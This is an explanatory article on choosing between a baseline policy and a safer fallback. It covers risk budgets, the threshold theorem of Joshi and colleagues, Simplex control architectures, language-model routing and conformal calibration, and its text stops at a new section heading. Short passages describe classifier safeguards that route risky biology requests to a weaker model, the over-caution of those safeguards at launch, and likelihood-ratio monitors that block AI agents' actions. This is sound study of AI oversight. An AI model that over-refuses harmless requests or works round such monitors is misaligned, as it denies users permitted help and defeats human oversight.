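# When to switch from a baseline policy to a safer fallback

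## The decision and its parts

Many automated systems have a usual way of acting and a fallback that is less likely to do harm but is slower, more expensive or less effective. An aircraft can switch from a new flight controller to an older, simpler one. A diagnostic program can order another test instead of acting on its best guess. The switching rule is the function that chooses between the two options based on what the system can observe at the time. Statistics, control engineering and machine learning all have theories of such rules, often with different names for the same parts.

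In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a service that answers questions with two language models (programs that produce text). On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, they paired a small model that answers at once with a model eight times the size that writes out its reasoning first. The small model is the *baseline policy*, which the service follows unless there is reason to depart from it. The large model is the *fallback policy*, which is slower, more expensive and less likely to be wrong. A *violation* is the event the designer wants to prevent or limit, in this case a wrong answer. More generally, Joshi and colleagues define a loss ℓ(a, y), which measures the harm of taking action a when the truth turns out to be y, and count a violation whenever the loss reaches a cutoff c. The *violation risk* is the probability of a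 violation, either over all questions or for one in particular, and the *risk budget*, written ε, is the largest violation risk the designer will accept. The *switch rate* is the share of decisions on which the system departs from the baseline, which for this service is the share of questions that go to the large model.

The fallback can be the less capable of the two policies. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an example. Small automated classifiers screen requests to the company's Fable 5 model, and when one detects a biology task that could be dangerous, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. The violation in this case is serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and Opus 5 is the safer model because it can give less of that help.

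Switching between policies can work better than using either one all the time. Used alone, the small question-answering model gets roughly 41% of the questions wrong (the rate implied by the results that Joshi and colleagues report for mixing the two models at random). The large model gets 23.4% wrong, but it uses long reasoning even on easy questions. The tradeoff is sharper in a medical example from the same paper, where a program looks at a chest X-ray and picks one of four actions: nothing, antibiotics, quarantine or additional testing. With the cutoff for a violation set at a loss of 7, the baseline commits violations in 4% of cases, above a 2% limit. Additional testing for everyone eliminates violations but raises the average loss from 0.53 to 3.42, because most of that testing is unnecessary. A rule that replaced the baseline's choice with additional testing for 6% of patients met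 the 2% limit with an average loss of 0.63.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows the drawbacks of an over-cautious rule. At launch, almost all biology requests went to the fallback, so people with harmless questions about lab results or symptoms got the weaker model. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's own testing. Customers whose biology requests trip the classifier also pay for both the refused attempt and the fallback's answer, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*.

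Staying with the cheap option can also be expensive, because small models fail more often and may need several rounds of correction, which can cancel the saving, as Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose* notes. The switching rule also costs money to run. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* reports a test of a router by the software company LangChain, in which the model that judged whether the work was still on track accounted for up to 21.2% of the total cost.

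### What the rule should maximise

Many switching rules can meet the same budget, so the designer also needs an objective. Joshi and colleagues maximise *agreement with the baseline*, the probability that the system does what the baseline would have done. This objective suits a baseline that people have reason not to change, such as a clinical workflow or a rule that a regulator has approved. For this objective, they prove that the best rule compares a single number with a threshold.

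The second objective, *expected reward*, is used mostly for agents that act repeatedly. A *state* describes the situation at one step in enough detail to predict what each action will lead to. A drone's state might include its position, speed and battery charge. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the state, acts, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and a limit on that cost. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that meet the limit.

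Control engineers often have a simpler goal, to maximize *time under the baseline*. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, work with aircraft models that have an unverified experimental controller and a backup safety controller. The goal is to use the experimental controller as much as safety permits. They express this in the reward framework by giving a reward for each step under the experimental controller and none for other steps. The switching rule then becomes a policy with two actions, running the experimental controller or running the safety controller.

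These objectives can favour different rules. Joshi and colleagues lowered the cutoff in the X-ray task to 2 and set the budget at 10%. The fallback was now the action with the lowest estimated violation risk for each patient. It had a lower violation risk than the baseline (7% against 24%) and a lower average loss (0.54 against 1.23), so a designer who cared only about loss would have preferred it for everyone. The agreement-maximising rule switched for just 16% of patients, used the whole budget, and had a slightly higher loss than the fallback, at 0.61. That rule is a good choice only if departing from the baseline is itself undesirable.

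### Four kinds of constraint

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways to write down a safety requirement for an agent that acts over many steps. For a switching rule, four broad kinds matter, and they permit quite different behaviour. (A *run* below is one sequence of steps from start to finish, such as a flight.)

1. A limit on the share of separate decisions that go wrong. In symbols, P(ℓ(π(X), Y) ≥ c) ≤ ε, where π(X) is the action taken in situation X and Y is the outcome. With ε = 0.05, a service that answers 10,000 questions may get 500 of them wrong on average. All 500 may be chemistry questions, since the limit applies to the average over everything the service sees.
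2. A limit on the expected number of violations over a run. This one tolerates a disastrous run if enough others are clean: a hundred violations in one flight out of a hundred count the same as one violation in every flight.
3. A limit on the probability that a run contains any violation, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint. Each bad run counts once, however bad it gets. That makes sense for a crash, after which there is nothing left to protect. For violations that can recur it is odd, because a system that has already committed one can commit more without any effect on the constraint.
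4. No violation at all. Miller and colleagues call a switching policy safe only if the probability of a run that enters an unsafe state is exactly zero. There is no budget to spend here, and good runs cannot make up for bad ones. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* notes the general point that a cost limit on every run, with probability one, is stricter than a limit on the expected cost.

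For the second kind, the usual formula multiplies each step's cost by a discount factor that shrinks as the run goes on, so a late violation counts for less than an early one. Someone who wants a plain count of violations has to leave out the discount.

A limit on the risk of each decision can still allow a large risk over a whole run. If each step independently carries a violation risk of 0.001, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. That chance is under 10% after 100 steps and over 99% after 5,000. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must be about 0.00001, a hundredth of the risk in this example. Reliability engineers use a continuous version of the same calculation. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on slides by Lui Sha, gives the probability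 of surviving a mission of length t as e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate.

Independence does a lot of work in that calculation. The same risk per step, and the same expected number of violations, can go with almost any probability that a run contains one:

| How violations fall over runs of 1,000 steps | Risk per step | Expected violations per run | Chance of any violation in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
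| One run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step; the rest are clean | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Each step is independent | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| Every run has exactly one violation, at a random step | 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

The first row shows the pattern of a persistent fault, such as a sensor installed wrongly on one vehicle in a thousand. So to determine how often runs will fail, the designer needs to know how violations cluster as well as the measured risk per step.

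However violations cluster, the probability of any violation in a run can never exceed the expected number of violations, because every run with a violation adds at least one to the count. A rule that keeps the expected number below 0.01 therefore also keeps the chance of a bad run below 1%. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a common way to avoid the joint chance constraint, which is hard to optimise directly, whereas expected counts add up from step to step. But in the first row of the table, the expected number is a thousand times the chance of a bad run, and a designer who relied on it would hand over far more often than necessary.

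### Three grades of fallback

The quality of the fallback determines which of these constraints a rule can meet. The best kind of fallback is *exact-safe*, meaning it never produces a violation, whatever the outcome. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives a small example from software. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a second program, proven to sort any list correctly, sorts it instead. The second program's only drawback is that it is slower.

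Whether a fallback is exact-safe depends on what counts as a violation. In the X-ray task, additional testing loses at most 6, when the patient is healthy, so it is exact-safe with the cutoff at 7 but not at 6. Exact-safe fallbacks tend to be safe because they commit to very little. Joshi and colleagues describe a predictor that may output a set of labels instead of a single one, where a violation is a set that omits the true label. Its exact-safe fallback is the set of all possible labels, which always contains the true one but gives the user no information.

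A second grade of fallback is safe *only from certain states*. Fallbacks in physical systems are mostly of this kind, because a vehicle has momentum and a controller needs time to act. Miller and colleagues point out that a collision may already be unavoidable by the time the safety controller takes over. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, and the switch has to happen before the system leaves it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable, so the fallback restricts what the baseline may do even on flights where it never takes over.

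The weakest grade is *safer on average*. The large question-answering model belongs here because it makes fewer mistakes than the small one overall but can be wrong on a question the small one would have got right, so a handover can cause a violation as well as prevent one. Opus 5 belongs here too, since it offers a malicious user less help, but still some. In robotics, *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) reserves "backup policy" for a policy with a guarantee from a recoverable set, and uses "fallback policy" for any candidate manoeuvre that seems to keep the robot safe over a short simulation. Other authors use both terms more loosely, so it's worth checking which kind of guarantee they mean.

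With an exact-safe fallback, a designer can meet all four constraints, if necessary by never using the baseline. With a fallback of the second grade, the designer can still guarantee no violations, provided that the run starts in the recoverable set and the switch always happens in time. A fallback that is only safer on average can't guarantee this. It can reduce the risk only to some level, and if that level is above the budget, no switching rule will help, so the designer has to find a better fallback or accept a larger budget.

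### Origins

The oldest version of the problem comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow, in papers of 1957 and 1970, let a character-recognition system decline to classify an input and worked out the best trade between errors and refusals. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* states his rule for two classes: with a refusal penalty of 0.2, the system answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. Chow assumed that the system knows these probabilities exactly, but real systems usually don't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option (2010)* notes. Constrained decision processes supplied the theory for agents that act over many steps; Wachi and colleagues take their model from Eitan Altman's 1999 treatment. Control engineers arrived at the same structure because they were worried about upgrades. In *A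 Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) observed that factories and defence systems were keeping outdated software because a faulty replacement could stop everything. Running several copies and taking a majority vote didn't solve this, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect and a bug in an upgraded majority brings down the system. They designed their Simplex architecture to let new components run in a live system even if those components contained errors. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the idea its best-known form, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

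## The best rule for separate decisions

The question-answering service and the X-ray program have a convenient feature in common: what they do with one question or patient has no effect on which one comes next. For decisions of this kind, Joshi and colleagues worked out the best switching rule exactly, assuming that the designer knows every risk involved. The designer has a fixed baseline policy π₀, a loss ℓ with a cutoff c, and a budget ε, and wants the policy π that solves this problem:

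maximise P(π(X) = π₀(X)) subject to P(ℓ(π(X), Y) ≥ c) ≤ ε

In words, the system should do what the baseline would do as often as possible while keeping the overall violation risk within budget. The solution uses three functions of the situation x:

- g₀(x) is the probability of a violation if the baseline acts in situation x.
- g∗(x) is the lowest probability of a violation that any available action achieves in x.
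- Δ(x) = g₀(x) − g∗(x) is the risk reduction from handing over.

The fallback policy here takes the least risky action in each situation. Where the baseline's action is already among the least risky, the fallback repeats it, so Δ(x) is zero exactly where the two policies agree. Many designers instead have a ready-made fallback, such as a larger model, which may be riskier than the baseline in some situations. The theory still applies if we limit the available actions in each situation to the two that the policies propose. Where the ready-made fallback is riskier, Δ(x) is then zero and the system keeps the baseline's action.

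Let G₀ be the average of g₀ over all situations, which is the overall risk under the baseline, and let G∗ be the average of g∗, which is the lowest overall risk that any policy can reach. The main result, Theorem 3.1 in the paper, has three cases:

1. If G∗ > ε, no policy meets the budget.
2. If G₀ ≤ ε, the baseline already meets the budget, and the best rule never switches.
3. If G∗ ≤ ε < G₀, the best rule keeps the baseline where Δ(x) is below a threshold τ and hands over where Δ(x) is above it.

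The third case needs some care about where τ lies and what happens at τ itself. Write B = ε − G∗ for the slack, meaning the risk that the designer can still afford after handing over everywhere. Every situation that stays with the baseline uses up some slack, in proportion to its Δ(x). The threshold τ is the smallest value t for which keeping the baseline wherever Δ(x) ≤ t would use at least B. If many situations have Δ(x) exactly equal to τ, keeping all of them could overspend. The rule then keeps only a subset E of them, with probability

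s = (B − the slack used by situations with Δ(x) < τ) / τ

and hands over the rest. If B = 0, there is nothing to spend, and the rule hands over wherever Δ(x) > 0. Throughout case 3, the overall risk comes out at exactly ε. The agreement with the baseline is P(Δ(X) < τ) + s when B is positive, and P(Δ(X) = 0) when it is zero.

### An example with five types of case

Suppose a system faces five equally common types of case, with the risks below, and ε = 0.15. The last three columns give the share of each type that three rules hand over when each rule just meets the budget.

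| Type | Baseline risk | Fallback risk | Δ | Best rule | Highest baseline risk first | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Three | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 67% | 39% | 65% |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Five | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 0% | no effect |
| Switch rate | | | | 33% | 48% | 52% |

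The overall risk is 0.224 under the baseline and 0.11 under the fallback, so a rule has to remove 0.074 to meet the budget of 0.15. Handing over all of type two removes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Handing over all of type three would remove another 0.036, but the rule needs only 0.024 more, so it hands over two thirds of type three. The theorem's formula gives the same answer starting from the fallback's risk, which leaves a slack of 0.15 − 0.11 = 0.04. Keeping types one, four and five on the baseline uses 0.028 of the slack, and keeping all of type three as well would bring the total to 0.064, which exceeds it. So τ = 0.18 and s = 0.012/0.18 ≈ 0.067, which means one third of type three stays on the baseline.

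Type one is the surprising row. The baseline fails half the time there, more often than anywhere else, and yet the best rule never hands it over, because the fallback fails almost as often. Five handovers of type one prevent as many violations as one handover of type two. A rule that ranks cases by baseline risk starts with type one, spends a fifth of all decisions on removing 0.01 of risk, and ends up with a switch rate of 48%. Random mixing does slightly worse. It has to call the fallback on 65% of cases, although the two policies act alike on type five, so it departs from the baseline on 52%. (In the question-answering test from the same paper, the gap at a 30% budget was 48% against 63% for random mixing.)

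Under the best rule, type one accounts for 0.10 of the remaining 0.15, or two thirds of all violations. This happens because the budget applies to the average and gives no extra weight to the worst-off cases. If the designer cares about the people behind type one as a group, the remedy is a better fallback for them or a second constraint.

### Where the threshold comes from

The derivation starts by getting rid of most of the actions. Under this objective every departure from the baseline counts the same, whatever the system does instead. A policy that departs may therefore as well take the least risky action, which can lower the risk and can't lower the agreement. That leaves one choice, the set S of situations in which to keep the baseline. The overall risk is G∗ plus the slack that S uses, so the problem becomes

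maximise P(X ∈ S) subject to E[Δ(X); X ∈ S] ≤ B

where E[Δ(X); X ∈ S] means the average of Δ(X) with situations outside S counted as zero.

Let λ be the weight on risk, in units of agreement. Keeping the baseline in situation x gains 1 unit of agreement and loses λΔ(x) to risk, so it is worthwhile exactly when λΔ(x) < 1. The rule therefore keeps the baseline when Δ(x) is below the threshold 1/λ.

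It remains to show that no cleverer rule does better. Take any set S that meets the budget, and any λ ≥ 0. Subtracting the price of the risk and adding it back gives

P(X ∈ S) = E[1 − λΔ(X); X ∈ S] + λE[Δ(X); X ∈ S] ≤ E[max(0, 1 − λΔ(X))] + λB

The first term on the right is an upper limit because the total is largest when a set includes all the positive values of 1 − λΔ(x) and none of the negative ones. The second is an upper limit because S stays within the slack. The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so it is an upper limit on the agreement of every possible rule. With λ = 1/τ, the threshold rule reaches this limit because it keeps every situation where 1 − λΔ(x) is positive, uses all the slack, and is unaffected by ties, where 1 − λΔ(x) is zero.

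In the example, λ is 1/0.18, or about 5.56. The ceiling is 0.2 × (0.72 + 0.50 + 1) + 5.56 × 0.04 ≈ 0.667, which is the agreement the best rule achieves.

The number of decisions that must be handed to the fallback for each unit of risk removed tells the designer what changing the budget would do. Raising ε from 0.15 to 0.16 would return 5.6% of all decisions to the baseline. Close to the limit of what the fallback can do, the same 0.01 change in risk affects many more decisions. Lowering ε from 0.12 to 0.11 means handing over all of type one, which is 20% of all decisions. It helps to plot this whole curve before choosing ε.

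### Risk reduction or baseline risk?

A common rule is to hand over when the baseline's confidence is low, which amounts to ranking by baseline risk. This rule needs only one estimate and often works. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied why with pairs of image classifiers in which a small model passes some images to a second one. They considered the reverse of the problem above, minimizing errors with a limited share of handovers. Their best rule has the same form, handing over when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than a constant.

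They also proved that ranking by the baseline's risk is just as good as ranking by risk reduction, Δ, whenever both put cases in the same order, for example when the fallback is equally reliable everywhere. In the five-type example, ranking by baseline risk gives the order one, two, three, four, five, and ranking by Δ gives two, three, four, one, five. Misplacing type one alone raises the switch rate from 33% to 48%.

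Two of their experiments show how the orders can differ. In the first, the second model was a dog specialist, trained on every dog image in a large collection but only a few per cent of the other images. The confidence-based rule passed it non-dog images on which the first model had low confidence, and the specialist was worse at those. A rule that compared the confidence of both models gained accuracy by passing on only the dogs. When the second model had trained on everything, the comparison brought little benefit. The other experiment created an image-recognition version of type one. The researchers gave random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of 100 classes, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The confidence-based rule still wasted handovers by sending images from them to the second model.

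Ranking by Δ is difficult in practice because the system must predict the fallback's errors without running the fallback. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the first model's outputs. It helped in both experiments. In a harder version, where the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images, a network trained one way fit its training images but failed on new ones. The extra estimate is worthwhile when the fallback is worse on some kinds of input than on others, but if the fallback is about equally good everywhere, ranking by baseline risk probably loses little.

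### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes exact values of g₀ and g∗, which nobody has. Small errors do limited damage because they change the decision only when the true risk reduction is close to τ. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between the true risk reduction and τ, so the loss in these cases is small.

Large errors can put the types in the wrong order. Suppose the designer of the five-type system believes that the fallback's risk on type one is 0.20, but it is really 0.45. The estimated reduction is then 0.30, so type one ranks first. The rule hands all of type one and about a quarter of type two to the fallback, and the designer expects a risk of 0.15, but the real risk is 0.20. Held-out data would reveal the excess risk, and a lower threshold would remove it. But no threshold can correct the order,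 so the switch rate would end up at 48%.

The theorem also allows only one constraint. Suppose the designer adds a second, that the risk within type one must not exceed 0.48. The best rule now hands over 40% of type one, all of type two and 56% of type three, for a switch rate of 39%. It hands over cases with a Δ of 0.05 while keeping the baseline for type four, where Δ is 0.09, so no single threshold on Δ describes it. The derivation still works with a multiplier for each constraint. The rule then keeps the baseline when λ₁Δ₁(x) + λ₂Δ₂(x) < 1, where each Δ is the reduction in the risk that its constraint limits. This still compares one number with one threshold, but the number now depends on both limits.

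"Separate decisions" means that the choice in one case doesn't change the cases that follow. The rule still works if violations cluster, since the constraint is on an average and clustering doesn't affect averages. It fails for something like a drone, where handing over now changes where the drone will be a second later, because Δ(x) at one step leaves out the effect on all later steps.

The assumption of finitely many actions guarantees that a least risky action exists, but a continuous range may not have one. For example, if a vehicle's risk keeps falling as its speed approaches zero, and it isn't allowed to stop, then every speed has a safer one below it. Joshi and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work. The derivation above still holds for continuous actions whenever a least risky one exists, but the objective looks strange because it counts a steering correction of a tenth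 of a degree as the same size of departure as an emergency stop.

Finally, the theorem requires that no single situation has positive probability. By a theorem of Sierpiński's, such a distribution can be divided into pieces of any size, so a deterministic rule can keep the baseline for exactly one third of type three. The assumption is nearly true for images or free text, where hardly any two inputs are the same. It is false if the system sees only the type. A deterministic rule must then treat all of type three alike and hand all of it over to the fallback, which gives a switch rate of 40% and a risk of 0.138.

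The alternative is to hand over each type-three case with probability two thirds, which restores the 33%. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, make the same point about systems that choose a language model for each query. The best rule can require choosing at random between models that tie, so earlier routers, which were deterministic, could miss the optimum. Some designers will object to choosing at random between two identical patients, and they will have to accept 7 percentage points more switching to treat both alike.

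### When departures cost different amounts

Counting departures makes sense if each one costs about the same. Often that isn't so, since a long question costs a large model more than a short one. Suppose first that there are two fixed policies, and that handing over in situation x costs cost(x). The designer now wants the lowest average cost that meets the risk budget. With a price λ on risk, in units of cost this time, a handover is worthwhile when λΔ(x) > cost(x), or

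Δ(x) / cost(x) > 1/λ

So the score becomes the risk reduction per unit of cost. If a handover in the five-type example costs 4 for type two and 1 for the others, the ratio for type two drops to 0.0625, below the ratios for types three and four. The best rule then hands over all of types three and four and 40% of type two. It switches on 48% of cases instead of 33%, and its average cost is 0.72, compared with 0.93 for the rule that ranks by Δ alone.

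Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, prove the corresponding result for medical and marketing decisions, where the aim is to get the most benefit from a fixed budget. Their example is a hospital short of intensive-care beds. Patients of type A gain 10 percentage points in their chance of survival but stay 20 days, while patients of type B gain 5 points and stay 5 days. A hundred beds save 1 patient a day if they go to type B and 0.5 if they go to type A, even though ranking by benefit would put A first.

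The cost of a handover is often unknown until afterwards. Kalashnov and colleagues show that the right score in that case is the expected benefit divided by the expected cost, not the expected value of the ratio. Suppose the fallback removes 0.1 of risk and costs either 1 or 9 with equal probability, and the system can't tell which in advance. The average of the two ratios is about 0.056, but the average handover costs 5, so the designer gets only 0.1/5 = 0.02 of risk reduction per unit of cost.

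The ratio rule may have to split a case at the threshold, just as the original rule had to split type three. If cases can't be split and the designer rules out randomising, finding the exact optimum is a knapsack problem, as *Towards Optimizing the Costs of LLM Usage* (2024) proves. (A knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of indivisible items that fits in a bag with a weight limit, and no known method solves every large instance quickly.) The difficulty hardly matters with thousands of small cases, because going down the list of ratios leaves at most one case to split.

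With more than two actions, the choice of fallback can itself depend on the budget. The system should pick the action a that minimises

cost(a, x) + λg(a, x)

When every departure costs 1, the best departure is the least risky action whatever λ is, so the theorem could fix the fallback in advance. But suppose a patient's risk is 0.30 under the baseline, a quick recheck costs 1 and lowers it to 0.10, and a full examination costs 5 and lowers it to 0.02. The baseline is best for λ below 5, the recheck for λ from 5 to 50, and the full examination for λ above 50. Since λ depends on the overall budget and all the other patients, the right action for this patient does too.

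Some actions are never right because a random choice between two others gives a lower risk at the same average cost. For example, an examination that costs 3 and lowers the risk to 0.08 is worse than tossing a coin between the recheck and the full examination, which also costs 3 on average but lowers the risk to 0.06. In *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules*, Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a general method that discards such actions, orders the rest by increasing cost, and compares the extra benefit per unit of extra cost at each step with a single threshold. Using several actions can greatly increase the gain from the same budget. In their simulated example, a budget of 0.2 gave a gain of 0.54 with one treatment, 0.60 with another, and 0.75 with both.

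Research on choosing between language models has produced the same formula. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) defines the problem as minimising expected cost while meeting a required average quality, typically 95–99% of what the strongest model achieves. Dekoninck and colleagues fix the cost and maximise quality, and prove that the best router picks the model for which estimated quality minus λ times cost is highest.

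### Chow's rule and the Neyman–Pearson lemma

In Chow's character-recognition problem, the fallback is to refuse, and a refusal is never an error. So g∗(x) is zero, Δ(x) equals g₀(x), and the threshold on risk reduction becomes a threshold on the baseline's probability of error. Chow put a cost c on each refusal instead of a budget on errors. Minimising errors plus c times refusals is the priced problem above with λ = 1/c, so his refusal cost is the threshold τ. When the cost of refusing varies from case to case, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the system should refuse if the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c(x). That is the same as refusing when g₀(x)/c(x) ≥ 1, which is the ratio rule for a riskless fallback.

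With a riskless fallback, type one in the five-type example moves from fourth to first in the order, because handing it over now removes all of its 0.50 risk. Refusing 74% of type-one cases, which is 15% of all cases, is enough to meet the budget.

Research on refusal often limits the error rate *among the cases that the system answers*, which is stricter than the same limit over all cases. In the example, a system that refuses 15% of cases and errs on 15% overall errs on 17.6% of those it answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a threshold on the probability of error is still optimal under this kind of limit, with a random choice at the threshold if necessary. To err on only 15% of the cases it answers, the system has to refuse 23% of all cases, including all of type one and some of type two. The threshold is then 0.30, twice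 the target, because safe cases lower the average error rate.

All of these results rest on the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. A statistician testing between two hypotheses chooses which observations should trigger an alarm, aiming to detect as much as possible with a limited rate of false alarms. The best test ranks observations by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In the switching problem, the designer chooses the situations in which to keep the baseline. Each situation x adds agreement in proportion to its probability and uses slack in proportion to its probability times Δ(x), so the ratio of agreement gained to slack used is 1/Δ(x).

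To see why ranking by this ratio is optimal, suppose a different rule hands over some type-one cases, making up 1% of all decisions, and keeps the baseline on an equal number of type-two cases. Swapping the two groups leaves the switch rate unchanged and lowers the overall risk by 0.01 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.002. The designer can use that saving to return some type-three cases to the baseline, so the original rule wasn't the best. A rule that no such swap can improve is a threshold rule. According to *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024), later work extended the lemma to various constrained yes-or-no problems.

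*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the lemma to monitors that block the actions of AI agents. Among all rules that miss at most a given share of the harmful actions, a threshold on the likelihood ratio blocks the fewest harmless ones. This also fits the ratio rule. Blocking an action that is harmful with probability p removes p of risk, and the only downside is the 1 − p chance that the action was harmless. The score is therefore p/(1 − p), which rises with p, so the monitor can block the actions that are most likely to be harmful.

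## Setting the threshold from data

The best rule for separate decisions switches to the fallback when the risk reduction Δ(x) exceeds a threshold τ, but computing τ requires the true risks, and a designer has only estimates. Joshi and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to rank cases. They set the threshold by counting violations in *calibration data*, which are cases with known outcomes that were not used to fit the estimates.

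Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Fit a model on training data that gives the probability of each outcome y in situation x. The estimated risk of an action is the total probability of the outcomes for which that action would be a violation. The fallback takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, and the score is the baseline's estimated risk minus the fallback's.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases.
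3. Take each observed score as a candidate threshold t. Add two more candidates, zero (always use the fallback) and a value above every possible score (never use it).
4. For each t, count the violations that would have occurred if the system had handed over every case with a score of t or more. Add one, and divide by n + 1.
5. Keep the largest t for which the result is at most ε. If there is none, use the fallback for everything and report that no threshold passed.

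To illustrate the first step, suppose the cutoff in the X-ray task is 4, and the model gives a patient a 20% chance of being healthy, 50% of pneumonia, 20% of COVID-19 and 10% of another lung opacity. Antibiotics are a violation unless the patient has pneumonia, so their estimated risk is 0.50. Additional testing is a violation only if the patient is healthy, so its estimated risk is 0.20, and no other action has a lower risk. If the baseline prescribes antibiotics, the score is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

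The remaining steps use an example with 19 calibration cases, a budget of 0.15 and an exact-safe fallback. The cases are numbered from lowest score to highest, and the baseline commits violations on cases 8, 15, 17 and 19.

| Hand over from | Violations that remain | (Violations + 1) / 20 | Within 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 8 or any earlier case | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Any of cases 9 to 15 | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
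| Case 16 or 17 | 2 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Case 18 or 19 | 3 | 0.20 | No |
| Never | 4 | 0.25 | No |

The budget allows two violations, so the threshold is the score of case 17. The system hands over every new case that scores at least as high as case 17. Among the calibration cases, this threshold gives three handovers, one of which (case 18) was unnecessary.

The added violation sets a minimum sample size. Even if the calibration data contain no violations, the result in step 4 is 1/(n + 1). When ε is smaller than that, no threshold passes and the baseline never acts. A budget of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, the rule allows no violations among the cases the baseline keeps, so it hands over every case from the lowest-scoring violation upward. If the data contain two violations and the score ranks them no better than chance, the baseline keeps about a third of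 the cases on average, although a baseline with a true risk of 0.002 could keep a random half and still meet the budget.

### Why one extra violation is enough

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent cases from a source that doesn't change are exchangeable. Joshi and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.4 that if the cases are exchangeable and the fallback is exact-safe, the expected violation risk on the new case is at most ε.

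The 19-case example shows why. Suppose the baseline would fail on five of the 20 cases, including the new one. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the new one, so we can treat each in turn as the new case, set the threshold from the other 19, and see how often the new case goes wrong.

The rule switches to the fallback at the score of the third-lowest violation among the 19 calibration cases. Suppose the baseline would cause violations in five of the 20 cases, counting the new one. If the new case is one of the three lowest-scoring violations, the third-lowest of the others scores above it, so the baseline keeps the new case and causes a violation. If the new case is the fourth or fifth violation, it scores above the threshold and the fallback handles it. The baseline causes no violation in the other 15 cases. Three of the 20 equally likely possibilities therefore lead to a violation,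 so the risk is exactly 0.15. The risk is the same for any number of baseline violations from three upward, and lower for fewer than three.

This argument requires the loss to be *monotone* in the threshold, meaning that it moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. With an exact-safe fallback it is, because raising the threshold returns cases to the baseline, and a returned case can add a violation but can't remove one. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) had already proved the same guarantee for any bounded loss that is monotone in a single setting, calling the method *conformal risk control*. Algorithm 1 with an exact-safe fallback is a special case of their method.

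The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A useless score still meets the budget, at the price of too many handovers. Theorem 4.6 in the paper limits that price. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement with the baseline falls short of the best possible value by at most

C₄√(log(4/δ)/n) + C₅/(n + 1) + C₆ε_Δ

The three constants depend on the data distribution, and ε_Δ measures how often the estimated score and the true risk reduction can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The theorem assumes that cases are independent and that the risk changes without jumps or flat stretches around the best threshold. Quadrupling the calibration data halves the first term. Reducing the last term takes a better risk model, because more calibration data doesn't shrink it.

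The shortfall can be small even with little data. Joshi and colleagues simulated a task with 250 training cases, 200 calibration cases and a risk budget of 0.18. With an exact-safe fallback, the rule lowered the risk from about 0.232 to 0.175 and matched the baseline on 89.6% of cases, compared with 91.4% for a rule that used the true probabilities.

### When the fallback can fail

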